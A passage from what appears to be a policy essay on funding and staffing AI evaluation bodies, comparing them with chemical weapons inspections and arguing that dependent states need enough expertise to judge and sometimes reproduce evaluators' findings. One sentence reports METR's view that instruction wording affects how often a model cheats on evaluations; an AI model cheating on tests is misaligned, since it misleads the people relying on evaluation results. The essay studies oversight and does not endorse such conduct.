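A levy on the largest training runs would raise money from the developers who could best afford it. It could also make the agency dependent on the companies it inspects, but that risk is smaller if the agreement fixes the rate and a company cannot choose its evaluator or withhold payment after a bad result. Revenue would fall if developers trained fewer large models, so the agency would still need dues.

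### Whether judging a finding is enough

These protections would be of little use to a government that has nobody able to interpret the results. But it may not need a full testing institute, since on one view a state that relies on others' findings needs enough skill to judge them without being able to reproduce them.

Most of the chemical weapons evidence supports this. A laboratory would have added little to what another government could check about Ltamenah, and the disputes over Douma were mostly about interpretation. Similarly, an engineer who understood METR's scoring could see what was wrong with the 11.3-hour estimate without running any tasks.

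The argument fails when the published record is incomplete. The OPCW mission left toxicologists' objections out of its final report on Douma, so readers could not know that they had been raised. Skilled readers of an AI evaluation would have the same problem if a developer blocked an unwelcome conclusion. They also could not detect invented data unless someone else had tested the same model. Some evaluators must therefore be able to reproduce findings, and dependent states need a right to see the evaluators' work.

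Judgement also comes from practice. Brazil's army laboratory spent years taking the OPCW's tests before it evaluated other laboratories' answers. METR believes, for example, that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, and people who have never run an AI evaluation might not know this. They can get experience by testing public-weight models, which costs far less than training them. A small team could repeat published evaluations each year, though it would never see the secret models that an agreement was mainly about.

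Harack and colleagues propose another tool that would help such a team: *meta-evaluations*, or ways of showing that a private test measures what its makers claim. They would be imperfect, but a government could use them to question an evaluator without seeing the whole test.

This is a modest amount of expertise compared with a designated laboratory's, and it is probably the best first investment for a country that has neither. But officials also have to use it, and Australia was slow to consult its own AI specialists after the Medicare breach.
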